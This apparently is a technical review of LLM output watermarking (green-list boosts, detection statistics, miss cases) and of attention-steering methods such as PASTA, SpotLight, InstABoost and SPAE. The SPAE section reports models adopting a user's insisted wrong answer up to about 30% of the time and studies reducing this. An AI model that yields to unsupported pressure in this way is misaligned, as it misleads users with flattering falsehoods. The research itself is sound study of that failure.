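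To predict how many green tokens a text will contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues need a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are. They define the spike entropy of a set of probabilities p_k as

S = sum over all tokens of p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

where m depends on γ and δ. This sum is close to 1 when many tokens share the probability and smallest, at 1/(1 + m), when one token has all of it. Its form follows from the boost rule. Write α for e^δ:

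1. A token with probability p_k lands on the green list with probability γ.
2. If it does, the boost changes its probability to α·p_k / (1 + (α − 1)·G), where G is the green list's total probability before the boost.
3. Given that this token is green, G averages about γ + (1 − γ)·p_k, which is the token's own probability plus a fraction γ of everyone else's.
4. The average of 1/x is never less than 1 divided by the average of x. Putting the average value of G into step 2 therefore gives a lower limit.
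5. Multiplying by γ and adding up over all tokens gives

expected green share ≥ γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × S, with m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

The first factor is the green share in flat text, 88.1% for these settings. With m at 0.76, spike entropy ranges from 0.57 when one token is certain to almost 1 for a flat distribution. When one token is certain, the limit is 0.881 × 0.57, or 50%, the same as the green share without any boost. For ten equally likely tokens, spike entropy is 0.93 and the limit is 82%.

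The texts from OPT-1.3B had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which guarantees an average of at least 142.2 green tokens out of 200. The measured average was higher, at 159.5, because step 4 gives only a lower limit. The gap can be large for a single prediction. If one token has 90% of the probability and thousands of others share the rest, the lower limit on the chance of picking a green token is 56%, but averaging the cases where the likely token is red and where it is green gives 64%.

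### How weak evidence adds up

A single green token is almost no evidence of a watermark, since half of all tokens in ordinary text are green. Over a passage, the evidence grows quickly. The detector computes a z-statistic, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds its expected value in ordinary text:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens. For 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, ordinary text has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Watermarked text averages 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z of 8.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a z threshold of 4, which is about 128 green tokens in this example. Ordinary text should exceed that threshold only about three times in 100,000.

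The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the random variation grows only with √T. At a green share of 80%, z averages 3 after 25 tokens, passes 4 after about 45 and reaches nearly 19 after 1,000. Even a boost of 0.2, which multiplies the odds by 1.22, raises the green share in flat text from 50% to 55%. No reader could notice this change, but z would average 4 after 1,600 tokens.

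Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If 80% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, compared with 50% in an ordinary text, each green token multiplies the odds that the text is watermarked by about 1.6, and each red token multiplies them by 0.4. Over the average 200-token text from the experiment, the odds grow by a factor of roughly 3 × 10^16.

This calculation assumes the tokens are independent, which is false when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the name thirty times adds thirty green tokens to the count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

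The next table gives their results for three boost sizes, with half the vocabulary green, texts of about 200 tokens and a threshold of 4. The third and fourth columns are calculated for flat text, and the KL divergence per token measures how much the boost changes the model's distribution.

| δ | Multiplier | Green share in flat text | Cost in flat text | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
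| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.11 nats | 76.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 0.33 nats | 98.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.65 nats | 99.6% |

Raising the boost from 1 to 2 lets the detector catch most of the texts it missed at 1. Raising it from 2 to 5 doubles the loss in text quality and catches only another 1.2% of texts, so there is little reason to force the model to choose green-list words when a boost of 2, applied 200 times, is nearly as easy to detect. The detector did not flag any human text in these runs.

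All of the misses at δ = 2 were among the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy. Sampling luck does not explain the 1.6% miss rate, because the detector would miss only about one text in two million if every text had an expected count of 159.5 green tokens. In one of the missed texts, the model reproduced a quotation from a sports report almost word for word. That text had a spike entropy of 0.58, close to the minimum, and slightly fewer green tokens than ordinary text would have on average.

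Beam search can partly make up for a small boost. It tracks several candidate continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total score, so it can choose a slightly lower-scoring word now to reach several green ones later. Beam search with eight candidates raised the detection rate from 76.7% to 87.3% when δ = 1 and half the vocabulary was green.

### Calculating the boost in advance

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared a few values of δ and looked at the results. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, calculate it from a limit on how far the watermark may move the model's probabilities. Their formula for the KL divergence per token is

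cost = δ·γ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

where γ′ is the green share in flat text after the boost. This is the earlier formula for the minimum cost of reaching a target share, with γ as the starting share and γ′ as the target. The cost rises steadily with δ, so for a given γ each limit corresponds to exactly one boost. With half the vocabulary green and a limit of 0.1 nats per token, for example, δ comes out at about 0.94.

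Wang and colleagues then calculate how often the detector would recognise a text with these settings. They repeat this for different values of γ, each with the δ that reaches the limit, and keep the pair with the highest detection rate. They choose this pair once, before generation, and use the same boost at every step, whereas Deng and colleagues recompute the boost for each token.

The two watermarking papers seem to disagree about how large the green list should be. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a list with only 10% of the vocabulary gave one of the best trade-offs between average z-score and perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that larger lists are better when the detector must catch at least 80% of watermarked texts.

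Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper measures. At δ = 2, green lists with 10% and 38% of the vocabulary change the model's distribution by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.41 nats per token. In a flat text of 50 tokens, the small list has the higher average z, at 8.3 against 6.4. But the boost brings its green share to 45%, so its green count varies almost as much as the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. The larger list's green share is 82%, and its count varies less. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts, the average count is 4.0 standard deviations above the threshold for the small list and 6.0 for the larger one. The test therefore misses fewer boosted texts with the larger list, even though the average z is lower.

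The papers also measure quality differently. Perplexity is lower, which counts as better, when text is more predictable. In two of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, the watermarked version has roughly half the perplexity of the ordinary one. KL divergence would register such a shift whether perplexity rose or fell.

Wang and colleagues tested their formulas on texts of 50 tokens from small models in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The green shares they predicted explained at least 98% of the variation in the measured shares (R² ≥ 0.98). However, the fitted line could have any slope, so a formula that overestimated every share by a tenth would have had the same R².

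The formula probably overestimates the green share for predictable text, because it assumes that the green list starts with a share close to γ at every step. After "Barack", the list's share is almost 0 or almost 1. The average over many random lists is still one half, but the boost barely changes the share in either case. For OPT-1.3B at δ = 2, the formula gives a green share of 88%, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured 80%. A developer who sets δ this way should measure the green share on sample text before trusting the predicted detection rate, especially for code or other text with few good alternatives at each step.

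## Boosting chosen parts of the prompt through attention

Researchers can give an instruction in the prompt more weight by boosting its tokens' scores inside attention. An output boost can't do this, though it can make a model write certain words more often. PASTA, SpotLight, InstABoost and SPAE all amount to adding a number b to some tokens' attention scores just before softmax, which multiplies those tokens' odds by e^b. The methods differ in how they choose b and which heads they apply it to.

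### Four methods in one notation

Let c be the chosen tokens' total share of attention in a head before any boost, and let t be the target for that share.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method in which the user marks part of the prompt, such as the final instruction. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies each unmarked token's share of attention by a small number α, usually 0.01, then rescales all the shares to add up to one.

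Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, replaced the fixed factor with a target share of attention, t. At every step, their method, SpotLight, measures the share c that the marked tokens receive in each head. If c is below t, SpotLight adds ln(t/c) to those tokens' scores.

InstABoost, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), is the simplest of the four. It adds the same constant B to the instruction's attention scores in every head of every layer.

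SPAE (He et al., October 2026) uses the exact log-odds formula from the section on boost sizes. It is the only one of the four that divides the prompt into three groups. It boosts tokens that carry evidence, suppresses tokens in which the user merely insists on an answer, and adds nothing to the rest.

| Method | What it adds | To which tokens | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | ln α, usually −4.61 | Everything outside the chosen span | Selected heads |
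| SpotLight | ln(t/c), if c is below t | The chosen span | All heads |
| InstABoost | A constant B | The chosen span | All heads |
| SPAE, amplifying | log-odds(t) − log-odds(c) | Evidence | Softmax layers |
| SPAE, suppressing | ln α, here −1.20 | User pressure | Softmax layers |

### PASTA's reweighting is a boost of 4.6

Unlike the other methods, PASTA changes the shares after softmax, but multiplying shares by α and rescaling them is equivalent to adding ln α to the scores beforehand. At its usual setting of α = 0.01, PASTA in effect subtracts 4.61 from every unmarked token's score. This is the same as adding 4.61 to every marked token's score, which multiplies the marked tokens' odds by 100.

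Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, write PASTA in this additive form. Adding a constant to the highlighted tokens' scores before softmax leaves the ratios among their attention shares unchanged. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues multiply instead, warning that adding a large constant to the highlighted tokens would make their attention almost uniform. That is true of a constant added to the shares after softmax, which would swamp the differences between them.

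### Why SpotLight misses its target

SpotLight's formula would be exact if multiplying a share by t/c simply gave t. But the shares must still add up to one. After the boost, the chosen tokens have a weight of t and the others still have 1 − c, so the total is 1 + t − c and the new share is

new share = t / (1 + t − c)

This is below t whenever c is. Suppose an instruction has 2% of a head's attention and the target is 30%. SpotLight adds ln(0.30/0.02), or 2.71, which raises the share to 0.30/1.28, or 23.4%. Reaching 30% would take a boost of 3.04, the target log-odds minus the current log-odds, −0.85 − (−3.89). SPAE would add this amount. SpotLight's boost is 0.34 too small because it leaves out ln(0.98/0.70), the logarithm of the factor by which the other tokens' combined share has to shrink, from 98% to 70%.

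| Target | SpotLight's boost from 2% | Share it reaches | Exact boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 9.3% | 1.69 |
| 30% | 2.71 | 23.4% | 3.04 |
| 50% | 3.22 | 33.8% | 3.89 |
| 90% | 3.81 | 47.9% | 6.09 |

The error is small for low targets but grows quickly as the target rises. When the starting share is close to zero, the span gets only about half of the attention even with a target of 100%. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the same formula in an appendix and show that the new share always lies between t/(1 + t) and t. Guardieiro and colleagues therefore overstate what SpotLight does when they describe it as ensuring that the instruction gets at least the target share.

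Falling short of the target may even help. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with a version that scales the shares after softmax to match the target. That version did worse, especially at high targets, and they argue that this is because the scaling disturbs the structure of the distribution. But if it also rescales the other tokens so that the shares add up to one, it is equivalent to using a larger boost before softmax, just as PASTA is equivalent to a boost before softmax. In that case, the experiment shows that the stronger boost did more harm. If it doesn't rescale them, the read-out is no longer an average, which could also explain the result.

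### A fixed boost or a fixed share

The choice between a constant and a target matters most in heads that give the instruction very little attention. The next table applies typical settings of each method to four heads. PASTA uses an α of 0.01, SpotLight uses a target of 30%, and InstABoost uses a multiplier of 10, which is a boost of 2.30. SPAE's target is 50 percentage points above the current share, up to a maximum of 70%.

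| Share before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 27.3% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 70.0% |

A constant boost has little effect in a head where the instruction had almost no attention, and a large effect where it already had some. Setting a target share instead causes the largest change where the instruction had the least attention. To raise the instruction's share from 0.01% to 23.1%, SpotLight has to add 8.0 to its scores, which multiplies the odds by 3,000. If that head normally tracks something unrelated, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, nearly a quarter of its read-out now comes from the instruction.

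Guardieiro and colleagues argue for InstABoost on the grounds that a small constant boost hardly changes heads with a negligible share for the instruction, so nobody has to work out which heads to leave alone. But a constant boost loses its effect in long prompts, where the instruction's starting share tends to be lower. Setting a target share instead adjusts for this automatically.

Constants also take less computation to apply. InstABoost uses a boost fixed in advance, while SpotLight has to compute the attention shares once to find the boost and again to apply it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average time per prompt on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds.

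### PASTA and the choice of heads

PASTA's multiplier of 100 is too strong to apply to every attention head. When Zhang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B, the model produced valid JSON less often than with no steering. To find the heads where the boost helps, they steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads for each task, and kept those near the top of every ranking. Steering 50 to 100 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads worked best.

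They tested the method on four tasks. In two, the model had to follow an instruction about a biography, either giving the person's occupation as JSON or replacing "he" and "she" with "they". In the third, it had to name the person's occupation, with the first sentence of the biography highlighted. In the fourth, CounterFact, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one, with the new one highlighted. The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy with the prompt alone, with three worked examples added, and with PASTA. "Other tasks" means that the search for heads did not use the task being tested.

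| Task | Prompt alone | Worked examples | PASTA, heads from other tasks | PASTA, heads from all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
| Correct occupation in the JSON | 54.9% | 73.6% | 49.1% | 85.1% |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8% | 59.1% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Occupation from biography | 87.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| New fact preferred to old | 58.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

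These are large gains, and most of them remain when the heads come from other tasks. But the second row shows that a model can follow the format better while getting the content wrong more often. On GPT-J, the other model tested, the boost raised valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered correct occupations from 25.1% to 18.6%. Adding heads improved instruction following up to a point, after which the answers got worse.

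Marking the instruction with asterisks, without PASTA, lowered LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0% to 18.6%. LLaMA-7B and GPT-J were released before most models were trained to follow instructions, so their weak baselines may exaggerate how much PASTA would help a current model.

The search for heads is slow. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, calculate that searching a model with 1,024 heads using 1,000 examples takes more than a million runs. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) puts the search time at about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for its own method of choosing heads.

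AutoPASTA, the method in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, shortens the search by testing whole layers first and then individual heads in the best few layers. If it keeps 6 of 32 layers, it needs about 4.5 times fewer tests. AutoPASTA also doesn't need a person to mark the text. The model first copies out the sentence that best supports an answer, and a small second model finds the closest match in the original passage. PASTA then boosts attention to that sentence when the model answers.

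In one example, a passage stated that the Continental Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776, and issued the Declaration two days later. When asked for the date of the vote, the model Vicuna-7B answered July 4, but it answered July 2 when the key sentence was boosted. Across two question-answering datasets, AutoPASTA raised the exact-match score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by an average of 8.99% compared with prompting the model in two steps.

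Venkateswaran and Contractor reached a different conclusion about which heads to steer. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering all heads worked best, and steering a single head or a single layer often did worse than no steering. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on the size of the boost. In a head where the instruction already gets 20% of the attention, SpotLight with a target of 30% adds 0.41 to the instruction's scores, whereas PASTA adds 4.61 and leaves 3.8% of the attention for the rest of the prompt. The models also differed, so boost size is probably not the whole explanation.

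### InstABoost's theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues support InstABoost with a theory of why attention boosts work, building on a framework called Logicbreaks. The framework treats a transformer layer as applying rules of the form "if these facts hold, add this one". Attention determines how much each applicable rule contributes. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the text.

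Suppose that m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, all with equal scores. Adding B to the instruction rules gives each of them a share of e^B / (m·e^B + k) and each competing rule a share of 1 / (m·e^B + k). The ratio between the two is e^B. To overturn the instruction, the competing rules would then have to push harder by a factor of

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With 10 instruction rules, 40 competing rules and a multiplier of 10, this factor is 140/50, so the boost multiplies the ratio by 10 but makes the instruction only 2.8 times as hard to override. The factor approaches e^B only if most of the applicable rules come from the instruction. With one instruction rule and 999 competing rules, it is 1.009, so the boost barely protects the instruction.

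The theory also predicts that too strong a boost will make the answer less relevant to the question. In the example with 50 rules, the competing rules' total share falls from 80% to 29%, and some of those rules may contain facts that the answer needs.

The equal scores are a strong assumption. In a trained head, the ratio of an instruction token's attention weight to another token's can start almost anywhere, and the boost multiplies it by e^B. The theory is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but not for choosing B.

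Guardieiro and colleagues checked the predictions on a small model trained to solve logic puzzles. Certain suffixes make this model drop a fact or fail to apply a rule, and repeating a suffix strengthens its effect. It took more repetitions to cause an error when B was larger. Without a suffix, a B of 2.5 lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this model, but weaker evidence for it in language models, because this model was built to match the theory.

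### InstABoost's results on Llama 3

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers tried multipliers from 1 to 20 (B from 0 to 3.0) on separate validation data and chose the most successful value that kept the text reasonably fluent. The next table gives the average success rate for four types of task, with 95% confidence intervals. In the emotion tasks, the instruction might tell the model to answer as if it felt deep sadness.

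| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0% ± 5 | 4.3% ± 2 | 59.0% ± 7 | 5.0% ± 4 |
| Instruction, no boost | 86.0% ± 5 | 69.3% ± 5 | 62.5% ± 7 | 64.0% ± 10 |
| PASTA | 88.5% ± 4 | 82.3% ± 4 | 56.0% ± 7 | 58.0% ± 9 |
| SpotLight | 79.0% ± 6 | 92.7% ± 3 | 58.0% ± 7 | 58.0% ± 9 |
| InstABoost | 92.5% ± 3 | 88.0% ± 4 | 62.5% ± 7 | 62.0% ± 9 |

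Boosting helped most clearly in the emotion tasks, where all three methods beat the plain instruction by at least 13 points and SpotLight scored slightly higher than InstABoost. In the persona tasks, InstABoost gained 6.5 points over the plain instruction, while SpotLight lost 7. In question answering and toxicity, no boost improved on the plain instruction, and the differences between the methods were well within the margins of error.

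Writing the instruction helped far more than boosting it. In the persona tasks, the instruction raised success by 70 points, and the best boost added another 6.5. Guardieiro and colleagues emphasise that InstABoost never does worse than the plain instruction. The averages fit this claim, except for a two-point drop on the toxicity task that is probably noise.

The comparison is a little unfair to PASTA. InstABoost's multiplier could take any value up to 20, and SpotLight's target could range from 10% to 30% in steps of five percentage points, but PASTA's α was fixed at 0.01, and so was its rule for selecting heads. PASTA might have done better with a multiplier of 10.

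### SPAE: boosting evidence and suppressing pressure

The three earlier methods raise the share of attention that goes to whatever the user marks. He et al. study prompts where this could backfire because two parts of the text favour different answers. A model should change its answer when a passage gives it new information, but not just because the user insists. A method that makes the model more responsive to its context may make both kinds of change more likely.

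To measure this, they built CoPE-Bench, which puts each question to the model in six conditions. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with a passage altered to say Melbourne:

| Condition | What the prompt adds | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Canberra |
| Correct pressure | The user insists on Canberra | Canberra |
| Incorrect pressure | The user insists on Sydney | Canberra |
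| Consistent passage | A passage says Canberra | Canberra |
| Conflicting passage | A passage says Melbourne | Melbourne |
| Both | The passage says Melbourne and the user insists on Sydney | Melbourne |

The three answers in the last condition all differ, so the reply shows whether the model kept its original answer, gave in to the user or used the passage. The conflicting passages are deliberately false, so a model scores well by following the supplied text, not by being factually correct. He and colleagues score each model only on the test questions it answers correctly in the neutral condition, which left 182 of the 300 for Qwen3.5-9B.

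SPAE runs the model twice. In the first run, the model quotes the parts of the prompt that apply pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. In the second run, which produces the answer, SPAE changes the attention scores in two steps. Suppose in one head the pressure tokens receive 20% of the attention, the evidence receives 10% and everything else receives 70%.

1. SPAE adds ln 0.3, or −1.20, to the pressure tokens. Their share falls to 7.0%, and the evidence rises to 11.6%.
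2. The target for the evidence is 50 points higher, at 61.6%. The difference in log-odds is 2.50, so SPAE adds 2.50 to the evidence tokens.

The evidence now gets 61.6% of the attention, the pressure 3.0% and everything else 35.3%. The pressure's share falls twice, because the second boost also takes attention from every token outside the evidence.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the unmodified model adopted the user's wrong answer in 24.5% of cases. AutoPASTA raised this to 30.8%, while SPAE lowered it by about three quarters, to 6.0%. Comparing SPAE only with AutoPASTA would therefore overstate SPAE's effect. The unmodified model followed the conflicting passage in 50.5% of cases, compared with 58.2% with AutoPASTA and 60.2% with SPAE. The two-point difference between SPAE and AutoPASTA is too small to separate from chance.

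He and colleagues combine the two rates in a single figure, called selectivity, by subtracting the rate of following pressure from the rate of following the passage. SPAE had the highest selectivity of any practical method on all five models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18.9 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| AutoPASTA | 31.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
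| SPAE, random tokens | 17.2 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| SPAE | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| SPAE, tokens from the dataset's annotations | 55.0 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 58.3 |

The row with random tokens is the most useful control in these papers because it keeps SPAE's formulas, settings and number of tokens, and changes only which tokens are chosen. Selectivity on Qwen3.5-9B falls from 54.1 to 11.8, below the unmodified model's 26.1. So the gains depend on finding the right tokens, not on disturbing attention in general. The last row shows that the tokens the model chooses itself work nearly as well as the annotated ones on most of the five.

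The results are less informative about the exact log-odds formula. AutoPASTA can only amplify, while SPAE also suppresses, and the two differ mostly in resistance to pressure, which suppression targets directly. Testing the formula would require replacing it with a constant boost on the same evidence tokens while keeping the suppression.

The strength of the suppression also matters. Masking the pressure tokens completely, which is a boost of minus infinity, cut pressure following on Qwen3.5-9B to 1.9%, but accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. A moderate boost of −1.20 kept nearly all of the benefit without making the model disregard users who were correct, with accuracy in those cases at 97.8%.

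He and colleagues also ran a version in which the claim and the passage arrive after the model has already answered. As a simple alternative to SPAE, they tried a system prompt that explains the difference between evidence and unsupported claims. On Qwen3.8-27B, the prompt raised selectivity from 37.4 to 69.1, and SPAE raised it to 74.5. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt raised it from 9.0 to 39.0, and SPAE raised it to 56.6. The prompt alone achieved most of SPAE's improvement on the largest model and a smaller share on the 9-billion-parameter one.

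### Layers without softmax

Some newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, replace softmax attention with linear attention in many of their layers. A linear attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, rather than comparing the current token with every earlier one. It doesn't divide attention into shares over the context, so there is no score to boost.

The type that SPAE handles is Gated DeltaNet, where a number between 0 and 1 called the write gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary. SPAE multiplies the gate by 0.3 for pressure tokens and moves it halfway to 1 for evidence tokens. A gate of 0.4 would become 0.12 for a pressure token and 0.70 for an evidence token.

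This control doesn't follow the exponential rule. A gate of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, however strong the intervention, whereas a boost in softmax can always multiply the odds again. SPAE also has to act while the model reads the prompt, because the summary then carries the effect into everything the model writes. Without user pressure, Qwen3.5-9B followed conflicting passages 59.3% of the time with the gates for evidence left alone, 62.1% with the half-way adjustment and 67.6% with the gates fully open. An attention boost that covers only the softmax layers of such a model will miss part of how the prompt affects the answer.

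### Disagreement over settings

Kang and Kim retested PASTA and SpotLight on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that both did harm at what Kang and Kim took to be the recommended settings. No official code for SpotLight was available, so they wrote their own from the paper's description. They then looked for better settings. For PASTA they chose an α of 0.1, which halves the boost to 2.3, and for SpotLight they lowered the target from 30% to 10%.

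The next table shows the share of IFEval prompts in which the model followed every instruction. IFEval's 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The other two columns come from school mathematics problems that the model had to answer in JSON.

| Method | IFEval | Valid JSON | Correct mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
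| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |

With a target of 30%, nearly every answer had the right format, but most were wrong. Putting examples in the prompt avoided this trade-off, producing 98.9% valid JSON and 87.1% correct answers.

The improvements on IFEval at the milder settings are modest. With 541 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, and Kang and Kim chose the settings on IFEval itself, which tends to inflate the result. When they used the same settings on four other models, average IFEval accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +2.5 points with SpotLight and between −1.6 and +1.3 points with PASTA.

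Venkateswaran and Contractor chose SpotLight's target share of attention for each task from 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and reported that IFEval results stayed fairly stable across that range. Seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters followed every instruction in an average of 43.0% of IFEval prompts without steering, 43.9% with PASTA and 50.7% with SpotLight.

The baselines suggest one reason to trust Kang and Kim's later figures more. For Llama 3.1 8B without steering, Venkateswaran and Contractor report 42%, while Kang and Kim report 73.5%. Both teams had rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, but Kang and Kim found that this lowered accuracy by only about one point. The earlier paper also used the more lenient of IFEval's two scoring rules, which should have made its figure higher. Something else in its setup seems to have lowered the model's accuracy, and even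 with SpotLight the model reached only 51%, far below Kang and Kim's unsteered 73.5%. A boost may therefore help mainly when the setup is poor.

Kang and Kim, like the other teams, tested a method of their own, and in each paper the new method outperforms the older ones. Theirs lengthens the instruction's keys instead of adding to its scores, and checks each token before accepting it. The original model must give the steered model's preferred token at least half the probability it gives its own first choice, so the token's output score can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, below the highest score. Adding this check to PASTA and SpotLight at their stronger settings recovered much of the lost accuracy, which supports the view that those boosts were too large.

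Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025) use much smaller boosts in *COMPASS*, and apply them to the supplied context only when a classifier predicts that the model is about to state something unsupported. They cap the boost at 1.0, a multiplier of 2.7. Their pseudocode divides this among up to 16 heads in a layer, so with 16 heads, each would get 0.06 on average. They report that the rate of unsupported statements fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

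The experiments give good reason to think that an attention boost can change what a model does with a marked passage, and that the choice of tokens to boost matters greatly. They don't establish that any of the four formulas is better than the others, because the papers use different models, prompts and amounts of tuning. Changing SpotLight's target from 30% to 10% moved its IFEval score by 16.6 points, while the two retuned methods, PASTA and SpotLight, ended up 0.2 points apart.

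## From attention shares to what the model says

A boost of 2.3 multiplies an instruction's attention odds by ten, but it does not necessarily multiply the odds that the model follows the instruction by ten. An attention share affects the choice of a word only through the read-out and the layers that follow it. In Kang and Kim's results, for example, PASTA and SpotLight at their stronger settings scored lower on IFEval than no steering.

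### What a boost does to one read-out

Suppose the boosted tokens have a joint share of s in one head. Write v̄ for the share-weighted average of their value vectors and ū for the same average over all the other tokens. The read-out is then

o = s·v̄ + (1 − s)·ū

The boost multiplies the weight of the boosted tokens by e^b. It keeps the ratios within each group, so v̄ and ū don't change. The weights now add up to 1 + (e^b − 1)s, and dividing by that total gives the new read-out:

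o′ = (e^b·s·v̄ + (1 − s)·ū) / (1 + (e^b − 1)s)

The numerator is the old read-out plus (e^b − 1)s·v̄. Subtracting o from both sides leaves

o′ − o = (e^b − 1)s(v̄ − o) / (1 + (e^b − 1)s)

The same change equals (s′ − s)(v̄ − ū), where s′ is the new share. The read-out therefore moves in a straight line towards v̄, by a distance proportional to the gain in share.

Suppose each value vector has two entries. The vectors average (1, 4) over the boosted tokens, which start with 10% of the attention, and (3, 0) over the others. The example assumes a model with no other heads, no further layers and no normalisation, in which the second entry of the read-out is the score gap between the desired answer and the only alternative.

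| Boost | Attention odds | Share | Read-out | Odds of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 10% | (2.80, 0.40) | × 1 |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 23.2% | (2.54, 0.93) | × 1.7 |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 45.1% | (2.10, 1.80) | × 4.1 |
| 5 | × 148 | 94.3% | (1.11, 3.77) | × 29.1 |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.96% | (1.00, 4.00) | × 36.5 |

Even in this simplified model, a boost multiplies the attention odds and the answer's odds by different amounts. The read-out can't move past v̄, so the score gap can't rise by more than 3.6, and no boost can multiply the answer's odds by more than e^3.6, or 36.6. Raising the boost from 5 to 10 multiplies the attention odds by another 148 but the answer's odds by only 1.25. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports this kind of plateau in audio language models, where steering accuracy had stopped improving by the time the boost reached 5.

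If the boosted tokens have the same average value as the rest, v̄ − o is zero and the read-out does not change, even if their share rises from 1% to 99%. For example, this would happen if a prompt contained only two copies of an instruction, with identical value vectors, and one of them were boosted.

The shift also depends on the tokens' starting share. It is proportional to the gain in share, so it is largest when the boost carries the tokens across the middle of the S-curve. If they start at 0.1%, a boost of 2 moves the read-out by 0.6% of the distance from ū to v̄. If they start at 99.9%, the same boost moves it by less than 0.1%, because the read-out is already almost at v̄.

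### From the read-out to an answer

The effect on the answer also depends on which direction of the read-out favours it. At a boost of 2, the read-out in the example changes by (−0.70, 1.40). If the score gap were the first entry instead of the second, the boost would halve the answer's odds. If the gap were half the first entry plus a quarter of the second, the changes would cancel and leave the odds the same. If the gap were three times the second entry, the odds would rise by a factor of 67, compared with the attention multiplier of 7.4.

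A real transformer adds several more steps. If every head in a layer receives a boost, each head's read-out moves in its own direction, and these movements can reinforce or cancel one another when the model adds the heads' outputs together. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vectors, so the boosted tokens may start with a different attention share there. Each layer also passes every token's vector separately through a feed-forward network, which is non-linear, so doubling a change in its input need not double the change in its output.

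Normalisation complicates this further by rescaling the vectors to a standard size before these steps. Suppose it scales every vector to a length of 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a boost first adds 6 to the second entry, the vector (3, 10) becomes (0.29, 0.96). The normalised first entry is then less than half what it was, although the boost changed only the second entry.

If all these steps change the score gap between two output tokens by c, softmax multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^c. This is the same exponential rule with c in place of b, but no general formula relates c to b.

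He and colleagues prove a condition under which changing one head's read-out does raise the probability of an answer. Let g be the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the read-out raises it fastest. The probability rises if

g·(o′ − o) > (L/2) × |o′ − o|²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change along the way. The left side grows in proportion to the shift and the right side with its square. If the shift points in a helpful direction, a small enough boost is therefore sure to help, but the guarantee runs out as the boost grows. It also covers only one head at one step with the other interventions held fixed, while SPAE acts on many heads at once.

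### Attention and choice in language models

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured how an attention boost affects a model's choice between tools, functions it can call, such as a weather lookup. Each prompt defined six tools and contained a request that only one of them could fulfil. Chen boosted attention to the right tool's definition in every head and layer, then compared the probabilities of the six tool names.

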